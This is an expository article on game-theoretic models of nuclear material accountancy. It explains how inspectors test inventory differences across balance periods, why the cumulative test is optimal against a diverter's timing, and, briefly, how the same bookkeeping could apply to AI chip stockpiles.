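# Inspection games over the timing of diversion across material balance periods

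## What does a material balance show, and why is there a game?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party checks whether another keeps to agreed rules, and the other may gain by breaking them unnoticed. Some of these games concern material accountancy, which means keeping records of a controlled material and comparing them at intervals with a count of what is there. The count almost never matches the records exactly, because scales, samples and chemical analyses all have errors. A party that wants to remove material can try to hide the loss in that ordinary mismatch, and it can take the whole amount at once or a little in each accounting period. Analysts use the game to work out which timing is hardest to detect, which test works best against it, and how often that test raises false alarms.

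Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) stress in *Inspection Games over Time* that this differs from quality control because there is an adversary. Unlike a leaking valve, which loses material at random, a diverter plans the loss around the inspection.

### Nuclear origins

According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious game-theoretic studies of inspections in the early 1960s. Work in those years dealt mainly with a nuclear test ban, and measurement error played little part in it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, changed the problem. Under *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities so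 that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes to weapons. Much of that material passes through plants as powder or solution, so inspectors had to reason about both imperfect measurements and possible cheating, and modelers brought statistical decision theory into their games.

Avenhaus and Krieger quote the safeguards' two stated aims, timely detection and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Much of the early theory came from the nuclear research center at Karlsruhe in West Germany. In May 1968, Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele laid the groundwork for a systems analysis of safeguards in *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy*. A few months later, Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues argued in *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis* (1968) that inspectors should follow the flow of material, with instruments at a few "strategic points",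 rather than think about isolated facilities.

Proposals for international agreements on AI would apply the same bookkeeping to AI chips, because training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. A state could declare its stock, log its purchases and let inspectors count the chips it holds. A state that wanted a secret stockpile would have to choose, like a state diverting plutonium, between one large removal and many small ones.

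### The balance equation

A material balance period is the time between two consecutive physical inventories, often a year. Take the stock at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and the result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The inventory difference compares this with the count at the end:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

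The older name for the inventory difference in nuclear safeguards is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. The books show 110 kg. If the count at the end of the year finds 108 kg, the inventory difference is 2 kg. The difference can also be negative, which means an apparent gain.

If every measurement were perfect, the records were complete and nobody had removed any material, the difference would be zero, because matter is conserved. When the stock consists of separate items, the difference should be zero, and the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* treats any other value as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Bulk material has to be measured by weighing, sampling and analysis, and the errors in these measurements mean that even an honest operator will nearly always report some difference.

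The usual size of that honest mismatch is the standard deviation of the inventory difference, written σ. In the simplest model the errors in the three parts of the balance are independent, and their variances add up:

σ² = var(opening stock) + var(net receipts) + var(closing stock)

With a standard deviation of 1 kg for each part, σ² is 3 and σ is 1.73 kg. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation of an accounting program, calculates each part's standard deviation from random and systematic errors. Random errors average out over repeated measurements, but systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, do not. For a measured 100 kg, a random error of 0.6% and a systematic error of 0.8% combine to 1 kg (the squares add, so 0.36 + 0.64 = 1). The full calculation also accounts for errors that partly cancel, as when a scale reads high at both the opening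 and closing counts, but the simple formula leaves this out.

The IAEA safeguards glossary lists the relative uncertainty that each type of plant should be able to achieve when it closes a material balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. On a balance of 1,000 kg of plutonium, 1% is 10 kg. This is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb.

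### Testing a single difference

With one balance period, the inspector uses one number, the inventory difference, to decide between two hypotheses. If the operator (the plant or state under inspection) has removed nothing, the difference scatters around zero. If the operator has removed an amount M, it scatters around M with the same spread. The scatter is the sum of many separate measurement errors, so a normal distribution describes it reasonably well. The inspector picks a threshold and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds it.

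This rule can go wrong in two ways. The inspector may raise an alarm when nothing is missing, which happens with probability α, the false alarm probability. Or the inspector may raise no alarm when M is missing, which happens with probability β, so the detection probability is 1 − β.

Inspectors usually settle on α before they look at the data, and α then determines the threshold. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function and U its inverse, so that U(1 − α) is the value which a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − α. The threshold is σ × U(1 − α). A removal of M shifts the whole distribution upward by M, and the chance that the difference lands above the threshold becomes

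1 − β = Φ(M/σ − U(1 − α))

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) starts from this formula. With σ = 1.73 kg and α = 5%, U(0.95) is 1.645 and the threshold is 2.85 kg, so the plant's difference of 2 kg causes no alarm. If the operator removes 6 kg, M/σ is 3.47. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 1.82, and Φ(1.82) is about 0.97, so the inspector catches this removal about 97% of the time.

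The table gives the detection probability for other amounts, with the same σ.

| Amount removed | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 kg | 22% | 7% |
| 3 kg | 53% | 28% |
| 4.5 kg | 83% | 61% |
| 6 kg | 97% | 87% |

The detection probability depends only on α and the ratio M/σ, so halving σ with better instruments raises it as much as doubling M would. Accepting a higher α also raises it, but each false alarm triggers an investigation of an honest operator, which is why the IAEA generally keeps α small and gives 1% as its example. When σ is large relative to M, the test is weak at any threshold. For the plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium and a σ of 10 kg, a removal of 8 kg has a detection probability of only 20% at α = 5%.

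The table also shows why timing matters. Halving the removal from 6 kg to 3 kg lowers the detection probability from 97% to 53% at the 5% level. An operator who needs 6 kg therefore has a reason to consider taking it in two portions, a year apart. Whether this helps the operator depends on how the inspector uses the two inventory differences.

### Why several periods need a game

Part of the difficulty with two periods is statistical. The closing count of the first year is also the opening count of the second. If the plant overcounts by 1 kg on that day, the first inventory difference comes out 1 kg too low and the second 1 kg too high, though no material has moved. The two differences are therefore correlated, and a test has to account for this. Standard methods can do so with a covariance matrix, a table that records the variance of each difference and how their errors vary together. If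 every count and each year's flow has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg, each difference has a variance of 3 kg² and the covariance between them is −1 kg².

They can't cope so easily with the other difficulty, which is that "diversion" has stopped being a single hypothesis. With one period it meant that M was gone. With two periods the operator can take 6 kg in the first year, 6 kg in the second, 3 kg in each, 1 kg and then 5 kg, and so on without end. Each such list of amounts, adding up to M, is a diversion plan. A plan that takes everything in one period is an abrupt diversion, and one that spreads the removal over several is a protracted diversion. (The IAEA uses "protracted" more narrowly, for small removals that add up to a significant quantity within one balance period.)

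Suppose the inspector is sure that the operator will take everything in the first year, and tests only the first inventory difference, at α = 5%. If the guess is right, the detection probability is 97%. But an operator who knows of this test will wait and take the 6 kg in the second year. The removal then doesn't affect the first difference, so the inspector raises an alarm with probability 5%, the same as with an honest operator. If the inspector switches to the second difference, the operator goes back to the first year. The detection probability of a test therefore depends on the operator's plan, which in turn depends on the test.

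Game theory treats this kind of problem as a game between two players, the inspector and the operator. A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does. The operator's strategy is a diversion plan, and the inspector's is a test, which is a rule for which sets of inventory differences cause an alarm. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

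Avenhaus explains equilibrium with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Suppose the fare is €2, the fine is €40, and checking one passenger costs €1. Nobody would pay if nobody checked, but checking would waste money if everybody paid. No fixed choice on either side is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomize, which is called a mixed strategy. The inspectors check 5% of passengers, which makes the expected fine for riding free (5% of €40) equal to the fare. Passengers dodge the fare 2.5% of the time, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks. Neither side can then do better by changing its rate alone.

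In the diversion game of Avenhaus and Zamir, the payoff is the detection probability itself. The inspector wants it high and the operator wants it low, and whatever one gains the other loses. That makes it a zero-sum game. The inspector may use any test whose false alarm probability is at most α, and the operator may use any plan that adds up to M. Each test has some plan against which it does worst, and the inspector looks for the test whose worst case is least bad:

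value of the game = the maximum over tests of (the minimum over plans of 1 − β)

With normally distributed errors, the inspector has a best test and the operator has a best diversion plan. The best test guarantees a detection probability of at least the value of the game, whatever the plan, and the best plan keeps the probability from exceeding that value, whatever the test. The inspector can publish the test without weakening the guarantee, since no plan can push the detection probability any lower. The best plan depends on the covariance matrix.

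This version makes three simplifications. First, the operator settles the whole plan at the start and sticks to it. Second, the inspector decides whether to raise an alarm only at the end of the reference period, the whole span over which the operator diverts M. Third, M is treated as a critical mass, so removing less is worthless to the operator and harmless to the inspector, and removing more has no further effect. The third simplification is more natural for a bomb, which needs a certain amount of plutonium, than for a material whose every extra unit is useful.

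An older Karlsruhe model did not fix M. *Criteria for Action Levels for Inspection Based on a Game Theoretical Model* (Höpfinger, 1969), presented to an IAEA panel in Vienna in August 1969, treated a single balance as a zero-sum game. The operator chooses how much to divert, and the inspector chooses the threshold at which to stop the plant and clean it out in search of leftover material. In examples for a reprocessing plant with about 100 kg of plutonium per half-year, raising the fixed penalty for getting caught a hundredfold or more lowered the operator's best removal only from about 4.7 kg to 4.3 kg. Doubling both the spread of the measurement errors and the inspector's safety margin doubled the best removal from 2.3 kg to 4.6 kg. Höpfinger advised building plants that are easy to measure. The model allows practically no false alarms, though, so the threshold is far out in the tail of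 the error distribution, and small removals are less likely to be detected than they would be with a test at the 5% level.

Officials and political scientists have often objected that such models treat a state as a likely cheat even though it has signed the treaty. The IAEA remarks that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. Avenhaus answers that the assumption follows from the idea of equilibrium. To show that a state does best by complying, one has to work out what it would gain by not complying, which means assuming a violator who plans well.

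In the zero-sum game, the operator is assumed to divert and α is given. In the wider conflict neither is fixed, and the players' interests are not strictly opposed, because a false alarm harms both. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore split the problem. For each α, solving the zero-sum game gives the test and the diversion plan. A second, non-zero-sum game then determines α and the probability that the operator diverts.

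## Which way of spreading a loss over time is hardest to detect?

For a given α and total M, the zero-sum game has an exact solution. The operator should take more in the periods that add more to the uncertainty of the overall balance. The inspector should add up all the inventory differences and test only their sum. Safeguards analysts call this sum CUMUF, for cumulative MUF, and the test on it the cumulative test. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) credit the result to a 1981 paper by Avenhaus and the statistician J. L. Jaech. Avenhaus (1982) gives a full proof in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*.

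### A plant with four balance periods

Suppose a plant closes its material balance once a year for four years. It makes five physical counts, one at the start of the first year and one at the end of each year. Each count and each year's net flow measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg.

As with two periods, each inventory difference has a variance of 3 kg², and neighboring differences have a covariance of −1 kg² because of the count they share. Differences further apart share no measurements, so their covariance is zero. This gives the following covariance matrix.

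| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Period 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Period 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Each row sum is the covariance between one period's difference and the total of all four, so it measures how much that period adds to the variance of the total. The four row sums add up to this variance, 6 kg².

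Adding the differences by hand gives the same number. Each of the three intermediate counts appears once as a closing stock and once as an opening stock, so it cancels. The opening count of the first year, the four flows and the closing count of the last year remain. Their six errors are independent and each has a variance of 1 kg², so the total has a standard deviation of √6, or 2.45 kg.

### The theorem

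Let S be the covariance matrix and **1** a column of ones. Then S**1** is the column of row sums, and **1**'S**1** is the sum of all the entries, which is the variance of the total. In this notation, which Avenhaus and Zamir also use, the solution is:

operator's best plan = M × S**1** / (**1**'S**1**)

inspector's best test: alarm if the sum of the differences exceeds √(**1**'S**1**) × U(1 − α)

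1 − β = Φ(M/√(**1**'S**1**) − U(1 − α))

If the operator of the four-period plant wants 6 kg, the best plan is to take 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg. At α = 5%, the inspector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 2.45 × 1.645 = 4.03 kg. The inspector detects the removal with probability Φ(M/√(**1**'S**1**) − 1.645) = Φ(2.45 − 1.645) = Φ(0.80), or 79%.

This is the formula for a single balance again, with the four years treated as one long balance period. In a single year, the same 6 kg had a detection probability of 97%. The longer period helps the operator because the total includes three more years of flow errors.

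### The proof

The proof begins with a case that favors the inspector. Suppose the inspector knows the operator's plan, a list m of the amounts to divert in each period, and only has to decide whether the operator has carried it out. Any set of four inventory differences has probability density f₀ if the operator is honest and f₁ if the operator follows the plan. Adding a small group of outcomes to those that cause an alarm raises the probability of a false alarm in proportion to f₀ and the probability of detection in proportion to f₁. If the probability of a false alarm can be at most α, the inspector does best by choosing the outcomes with the highest f₁/f₀ until that limit is reached. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this lemma in 1933.

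For normally distributed errors, the logarithm of f₁/f₀ is, apart from a constant, the number m'S⁻¹z. Here z is the list of observed differences and S⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The number is a weighted sum of the differences, and the weights are the entries of S⁻¹m. If the operator is honest, it scatters around zero. If the operator follows the plan, it scatters around m'S⁻¹m. Its variance is m'S⁻¹m in both cases, so the calculation for a single balance carries over:

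1 − β = Φ(√(m'S⁻¹m) − U(1 − α))

With only one period, the square root is just M/σ.

The operator wants the plan that minimizes this probability. Since Φ rises with its argument, that means minimizing m'S⁻¹m over all plans that add up to M. At the minimum, moving a small amount from one period to another must leave the value unchanged to first order, which requires all the entries of S⁻¹m to be equal. (Avenhaus gets the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier.) So S⁻¹m equals some constant c times **1**, and multiplying by S gives m = cS**1**. Since the amounts add up to M, c is M/(**1**'S**1**), which gives the plan in the theorem. The expression m'S⁻¹m curves upward in every direction, so this plan is the only minimum. The value there is M²/(**1**'S**1**).

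The entries of S⁻¹m are the weights in the inspector's test. They are all equal under this plan, so the best test against it is the unweighted sum.

So far the proof has assumed that the inspector knows the operator's plan. Zerrweck (1984), in *Bewertung von Test- und Schätzverfahren zur Entdeckung von Materialverlusten*, objects that in practice the operator can know the test in advance, while the inspector does not know the plan. The last step of the proof shows that the result is the same in either case. Call the detection probability in the theorem V. If the operator follows the best plan, then by the lemma no test with a false alarm probability of α has a detection probability above V. If the inspector tests the sum, every plan shifts the sum by exactly M, so no plan brings the detection probability below V. The best plan and the test on the sum therefore form an equilibrium, also called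 a saddle point in a zero-sum game.

H. Frick reached the same answer in 1979 for tests that use a weighted sum of the differences. If the weights are a, the detection probability depends on the ratio a'm/√(a'Sa). Against the best plan, this ratio can't exceed M/√(**1**'S**1**), because the Schwarz inequality gives (a'S**1**)² ≤ (a'Sa)(**1**'S**1**). Equal weights reach this limit. Frick's argument is shorter but covers only weighted sums, so the lemma was needed to show that no other kind of test does better.

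The lemma also applies when inspectors test the data along the way. Zerrweck points out that any scheme of interim tests divides the possible sets of differences into those that lead to an alarm at some point and those that never do, so the whole scheme is a single test subject to the same limit. If the operator takes 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg, no scheme of interim tests with an overall α of 5% can detect the loss more than 79% of the time.

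### Why the plan matters when the test treats all plans alike

The test on the sum has a 79% probability of detecting the plan 2, 1, 1, 2, and the same probability of detecting an operator who takes all 6 kg in the second year. An operator who faces this test therefore has no reason to prefer one way of spreading the 6 kg over another. In what sense, then, is one plan the best?

Each plan has its own best test, and for every plan but one, that test is more powerful than the test based on the sum. The table compares the two tests at α = 5%.

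| Removal in periods 1 to 4 (kg) | Test on the sum | Best test against this plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 79% | 79% |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 79% | 81% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 79% | 85% |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 79% | 94% |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 79% | 98% |
| 0, 6, 0, 0 | 79% | 99% |

Taking everything in period 2 is safe only if the inspector doesn't learn or guess the timing, whereas an operator who takes 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg in successive periods would be no worse off if the inspector knew the plan.

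The gain from knowing the plan can be large because the intermediate counts then become useful. To catch a removal in period 2, the best test weights the four differences in the ratio 8 : 24 : 9 : 3. The neighboring periods get some weight because each shares a count with period 2, and an error in that count shifts the two differences in opposite directions. Adding part of the neighbors' differences therefore cancels part of the error.

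But a test designed for one plan can fail against others. If the inspector uses these weights and the operator waits until period 4, the detection probability drops from 99% to about 13%. Even a test that favours one plan only slightly can do worse against others. Jaech had worked out the best weights for an equal loss in every period, which in this plant are 3 : 4 : 4 : 3. These weights raise the detection probability from 79% to 81% if the operator splits the removal equally. If the operator takes everything in the first or the last period, or divides it between those two, the detection probability is only 69%. Avenhaus agrees with earlier critics that a test of this kind suits constant losses, such as a steady leak, and doubts its value against deliberate diversion.

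An inspector could try to work out the diversion plan from the data and then test for it. Avenhaus discusses such a proposal by the statistician Shipley, who looked for the plan that best fits the observed differences and compared its likelihood with that of no diversion. The resulting test involves squares and products of the differences, and its detection probability is hard to calculate. Shipley's own numerical results for two periods favored ignoring the intermediate count. The problem is that the inspector has to learn the plan from the same noisy differences used to detect the diversion, and an honest operator's errors will also fit some plan.

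Rearranging the data doesn't help the inspector either. Avenhaus proves that the theorem gives the same detection probability if the inspector first converts the differences into any other set of figures from which one could recover them, such as a set with uncorrelated errors.

### More where the uncertainty is larger

The operator's best plan, 2, 1, 1, 2, copies the pattern that honest measurement errors typically make when they add up to the same total. Among many plants with honest operators, some will have four differences that happen to add up to 6 kg through measurement error alone, and the differences in those plants average 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg. Once the inspector knows the sum, the individual differences contain no further evidence, because they have the same distribution whether the sum came from errors or from a removal according to this plan.

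From this follows the rule that the operator takes more where the uncertainty is larger, although one has to be careful about which uncertainty. All four differences in the plant have the same variance, 3 kg², and still the operator takes twice as much in the outer periods as in the inner ones. What counts is the period's contribution to the uncertainty of the total. When the errors in counts and flows are independent, the row sums are easy to write down:

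- first period: variance of the opening count plus variance of the flow
- inner periods: variance of the flow
- last period: variance of the flow plus variance of the closing count

The intermediate counts cancel, but the first and last counts have nothing to cancel against, which is why the removals are larger at the two ends.

If the variance of the flow measurement in period 3 rises from 1 to 4 kg², the row sums become 2, 1, 4 and 2. The operator now takes 2.67 kg of the 6 kg in period 3, and the detection probability falls from 79% to 64%. If instead the variance of the count between periods 2 and 3 rises from 1 to 4 kg², the variance of the individual differences for those two periods doubles to 6 kg². But the row sums stay at 2, 1, 1 and 2, so neither the operator's plan nor the detection probability changes. To raise the guaranteed detection probability, an inspectorate should spend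 its money on measuring flows and on the counts at the start and end of the reference period.

The end-period effect depends on how large the counting errors are relative to the flow errors, and in a big plant it can be slight. Zerrweck models a reprocessing plant that handles 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year and draws up a material balance on each of its 200 working days. The operator's best plan is almost even, with about 1.1 times as much taken on the first and last days as on each of the others. With only two periods, both are end periods, and the operator takes half in each if their differences have equal variances.

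The number of periods does not affect the guaranteed detection probability, provided the flows and their errors stay the same. If the four-period plant took inventory only every second year, the diverter's best plan would be to take 3 kg in each two-year period, and the inspector would still detect the loss 79% of the time.

Avenhaus also considers an operator who can't or won't split the removal and takes all of M in one period chosen at random. If the inspector is limited to weighted sums, the best probabilities are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the expected amounts are again 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg. These probabilities are no longer the best if the inspector may use any test. The best test against this strategy is then not a weighted sum, because a single very large difference is strong evidence by itself. Simulations by R. Horsch in 1982 showed that the operator's best probabilities then depend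 on α, and Avenhaus found no formula for them. With an unrestricted test the inspector can do better than 79% against this strategy, so an operator who can split the removal should do so.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The proof uses normally distributed errors to show that f₁/f₀ depends only on a weighted sum. Whatever the distribution, removing M shifts the sum by M, so the test on the sum is equally likely to detect every plan for removing M. If the errors are not normal, though, the formula with Φ no longer holds exactly, and the test may no longer be the best one. For example, if the records contain occasional gross blunders, such as a misread label on a full container, a test that gives less weight to extreme values could do better.

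The second assumption is that both sides know the covariance matrix. In practice it has to be estimated, as Burr and Hamada (2014) note for a common family of tests on MUF sequences. The test on the sum needs less information than most, only the variance of the total, but a wrong estimate of that variance still affects the result. If the inspector of the four-period plant believes the standard deviation of the total is 2 kg when it is really 2.45 kg, the alarm threshold is too low and the false alarm probability is 9% instead of 5%. If the inspector believes it is 3 kg, the detection probability falls from 79% to 67%. But if the operator is wrong about the covariances, the plan they choose is no easier to detect than the right one, as long as the inspector tests the sum.

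Systematic errors are a bigger worry than estimation mistakes. Suppose the plant's flow meter has an additional error with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg a year, and nobody recalibrates it, so the error is the same in all four years. This adds 0.25 kg² to every entry in the matrix, including the zeros. The row sums become 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the variance of the total rises from 6 to 10 kg². The best plan flattens to 1.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.8 kg. The detection probability falls from 79% to 60%, even though the variance of each individual difference rises only from 3 to 3.25 kg².

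In Zerrweck's model plant, the systematic error in the measured flow is only about half a kilogram of plutonium per day, but it has the same sign every day, so after 200 days the total has a standard deviation of 103 kg. At a false alarm rate of α = 5%, the inspector detects a removal of 40 kg only 11% of the time, and a removal of 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, only 5.9% of the time. The operator would have to take 338 kg before the detection probability reached 95%. The theorem still holds in this plant, and the sum is still the best test, but it is nearly useless. Zerrweck complains that other researchers kept designing cleverer tests for such plants when no test could catch the operator's best plan.

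Better measurement helps more, up to a point. If the plant recalibrated its instruments every day, the daily errors would be independent and the standard deviation would drop from 103 kg to 9 kg. A removal of 29.5 kg would then have a detection probability of 95%. To reach the same probability for 8 kg, the plant would need about fourteen rounds of calibration and measurement for every reading. Zerrweck doubts that the arithmetic is still meaningful at that point, since repeated readings converge on a value whose distance from the truth nobody knows. The report proposes guarding the plant so closely for a limited time that no material can leave. The differences from that period would reveal the systematic error, and the inspector could subtract it from later balances. This works only if the guarding is tight and the error stays constant afterwards.

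The third assumption, a fixed M, has little effect on either side's strategy. M does not appear in the inspector's threshold, so the inspector can run the test without knowing how much the operator wants. The operator divides any total in the same proportions, so someone who wants 3 kg takes 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 kg. M does affect the probability of detection, which in the four-period plant is 34% for 3 kg, 79% for 6 kg and 98% for 9 kg. An operator who values every extra kilogram will have to weigh that gain against the risk when choosing the total, but will still divide it in the same proportions. This no longer holds if the timing has a value of its own, for example if the operator needs some of the material by the end of the first year, because the theorem assumes that only the total counts.

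### When everything goes into one period

The minimization in the proof allows the amount for a period to be negative. Usually the row sums are positive, so the amounts are too. If a row sum is negative, the amount is negative too, which means the operator would add material to the plant in that period and take out more in another. An operator who can only remove material can come closest to this by taking nothing in that period.

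Avenhaus and Zamir work this out for two periods. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two differences and ρ their correlation. If ρ is below −σ₁/σ₂, there is an equilibrium in which the operator takes everything in period 2, and if ρ is below −σ₂/σ₁, there is one in which the operator takes everything in period 1. In both cases, the operator avoids the period with the much more precise balance.

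For example, let σ₁ be 1 kg, σ₂ 3 kg and ρ −0.5. The covariance is −1.5 kg², the row sums are −0.5 and 7.5, and for M = 6 kg the formula gives the impossible plan of −0.43 kg followed by 6.43 kg. The operator instead takes all 6 kg in period 2. The inspector's best test also changes, giving the first difference 1.5 times the weight of the second, because the precise first balance helps estimate the error in the imprecise second one. This test has a detection probability of 75% at α = 5%, against 73% for the plain sum. The operator can't exploit the unequal weights, because moving material to period 1 would make the loss easier to detect.

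Such cases need an unusual pattern of errors. If the differences are equally precise, ρ would have to be below −1, which is impossible. A shared count can't produce a negative row sum either, however inaccurate it is, because its error cancels in the total. Nor can a shipment booked in the wrong year, because it shifts the two differences by equal and opposite amounts. A negative sum would require the error in one period to recur in the other with the opposite sign and a larger size, as it might if a plant overcorrected an earlier mistake. Zamir (1991) describes the exceptions as "extreme configurations" of the covariances, outside which the cumulative test is exactly the inspector's equilibrium strategy in the two-period game.

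## Does testing each period separately help the inspector?

The test on the sum doesn't use any count between the first and the last. A plant that counts its stock each year has a balance for each year, and an inspector could test each balance separately. Separate tests would show roughly when material went missing, which the test on the sum can't do. They are also more likely to catch an operator who takes everything at once, but less likely, often much less, to catch one who spreads the removal over several years.

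### One threshold per period

Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, gave the inspector a threshold for each of n balances. The inspector raises an alarm if any of the n differences exceeds its threshold. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so the inspector has to divide a single false alarm budget among them. If the differences are independent, an honest operator passes all the tests with a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of passing each one:

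1 − α = (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₙ)

With α = 5% and four equal shares, each test gets 1.27%. Its threshold is then 2.23 standard deviations instead of 1.645.

The product formula needs independent differences, and neighboring differences share a count. Avenhaus and Frick solved this with a method that the statistician K. B. Stewart had published in 1958. At the end of a year there are two figures for the stock, the book inventory and the count. Ordinary accounting opens the next year with the count. Stewart used a weighted average of the two, choosing the weight k that gives the average the smallest variance:

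opening stock = k × book inventory + (1 − k) × count

k = var(count) / (var(book inventory) + var(count))

In the four-period plant, the book inventory at the end of the first year has a variance of 2 kg² (from the opening count and the flow) and the closing count has a variance of 1 kg², so k is 1/3. If the books show 110 kg and the closing count finds 108 kg, the second year opens with 108.67 kg.

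This choice of k also removes the correlation between the two differences. The first difference is the book inventory minus the count, and its covariance with the new opening stock is k × var(book inventory) − (1 − k) × var(count). That is zero only for this k. The other measurements in the second balance are new, so the adjusted second difference is independent of the first.

The adjusted second difference equals the ordinary one plus k times the first, so part of an earlier loss shows up again. At the three intermediate counts of the four-period plant, k is 1/3, 3/8 and 8/21. If the operator takes 2 kg in the first year, the four adjusted differences shift by 2, 0.67, 0.25 and 0.10 kg.

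Stewart's method assumes that errors in different periods are independent. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that it no longer removes the correlation if an instrument is not recalibrated between periods. The inspector then has to subtract from each difference its best prediction based on the earlier differences. Frick's *Spieltheoretische Behandlung von Materialbilanzierungsproblemen* first solves the game for independent measurements, then considers the mathematical difficulties that arise when measurements are not independent.

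### Which periods get the most attention?

In this game the inspector chooses how to divide the false alarm budget and the operator chooses how to divide M. Avenhaus and Frick prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Their proof uses the logarithm of the probability of a miss, which is convex in the inspector's choices and concave in the operator's.

In equilibrium, the inspector can't gain by moving a little of the budget to another period, and the operator can't gain by moving a little material. Together these two conditions determine the inspector's shares. Let φ be the standard normal density, σᵢ the standard deviation of the adjusted difference in period i, and kᵢ the weight on the books at the end of that period, which is zero for the last one. Then

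φ(U(1 − αᵢ)) / (1 − αᵢ) is proportional to σᵢ × (1 − kᵢ)

The left side rises with αᵢ, so a period with a larger right side gets a larger share of the budget. As with the test on the sum, the thresholds don't depend on M.

The rule is easiest to interpret when the counts are exact. Each year then starts from the count, every kᵢ is zero, and only the flow errors matter. Avenhaus shows that in this case both sides concentrate on the periods with less precise measurements. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 kg in the first year and 3 kg in the second, and the operator wants 6 kg in total, the operator takes 1.1 kg and then 4.9 kg. With an overall α of 5%, the inspector sets α at 1.1% for the first year and 3.9% for the second. The inspector can be lenient in the first year because the operator takes so little in it. The detection probability is 51%, compared with 60% for the test on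 the sum.

When the counts contain errors, the budget shares no longer depend only on precision. The adjusted differences of the four-period plant have standard deviations of 1.73, 1.63, 1.62 and 1.62 kg, so the last balance is marginally the most precise. It still gets the largest share of the budget, as the shares are 1.2%, 1.1%, 1.0% and 1.8%. A loss in an earlier year can still be detected later, because Stewart's opening stock carries part of it forward, but a loss in the last year is tested only once. The operator's best plan is to take 2.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5 kg.

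### Separate tests compared with the sum

The separate tests detect that plan with probability 50%, while testing the sum guarantees 79% with the same false alarm probability. The next table compares the two for other ways of taking 6 kg. It also includes a cruder version of the separate tests, in which the inspector splits the budget equally among the four ordinary differences and tests each against a threshold of 3.87 kg.

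| Removal in periods 1 to 4 (kg) | Test on the sum | Separate tests, ordinary differences | Separate tests, Stewart's differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 79% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 79% | 30% | 52% |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 79% | 53% | 73% |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 79% | 89% | 91% |
| 0, 6, 0, 0 | 79% | 89% | 93% |

The figures for the ordinary differences do not account for the correlation between periods. Because neighboring differences are negatively correlated, the true probability of an alarm is slightly higher than that column shows, for both an honest operator and a diverter.

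If the operator takes 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg over four years, no year's loss comes near the threshold of 3.87 kg. An alarm then requires a large measurement error that makes the loss look bigger, and the inspector catches this operator only a third of the time. If the operator instead takes all 6 kg in the second year, the loss is well above the threshold and the inspector catches it about 90% of the time. Testing the sum over all four years would catch this second operator less often, because the sum includes four years of flow errors.

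Stewart's opening stock recovers part of the evidence that the crude version discards, which is why the last column is higher throughout. The adjusted differences still contain the rest, since multiplying each one by (1 − kᵢ) and adding the results gives exactly the overall balance, with its variance of 6 kg². The weakness comes from testing the differences one by one, so that several moderately high values cannot together trigger an alarm.

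Avenhaus and Frick (1974) prove that a single balance over the whole reference period always guarantees a higher detection probability than testing each period separately. Their proof uses one diversion plan against which separate tests, even with the best set of thresholds, are less likely to detect diversion than the single balance is. In the four-period plant, the operator following this plan diverts 2, 1, 1 and 2 kg in successive periods. The central theorem from 1981 extends the result to every other way of testing the same differences.

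### More balances in a year

Inspectors might want more balances anyway, because they can't detect a loss until the period it happened in ends. Avenhaus and Frick therefore calculated how the number of balances per year affects the detection probability and the detection time. In their example, the flow errors over a year have a total variance of 63.26 kg² (a standard deviation of about 8 kg), while each count has a variance of only 0.013 kg². They considered losses of 28 kg at α = 10%, 32 kg at α = 5% and 40 kg at α = 1%.

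The table gives results for these three cases, calculated from their variances with the tiny counting errors set to zero. The flow errors are spread evenly over the year, so the operator takes the same amount in every period and the inspector gives every test the same share. The second figure in each cell is the average time until a difference first exceeds its threshold, given that this happens within the year.

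| Balances per year | 28 kg, α = 10% | 32 kg, α = 5% | 40 kg, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99%, 12 months | 99%, 12 months | 99.7%, 12 months |
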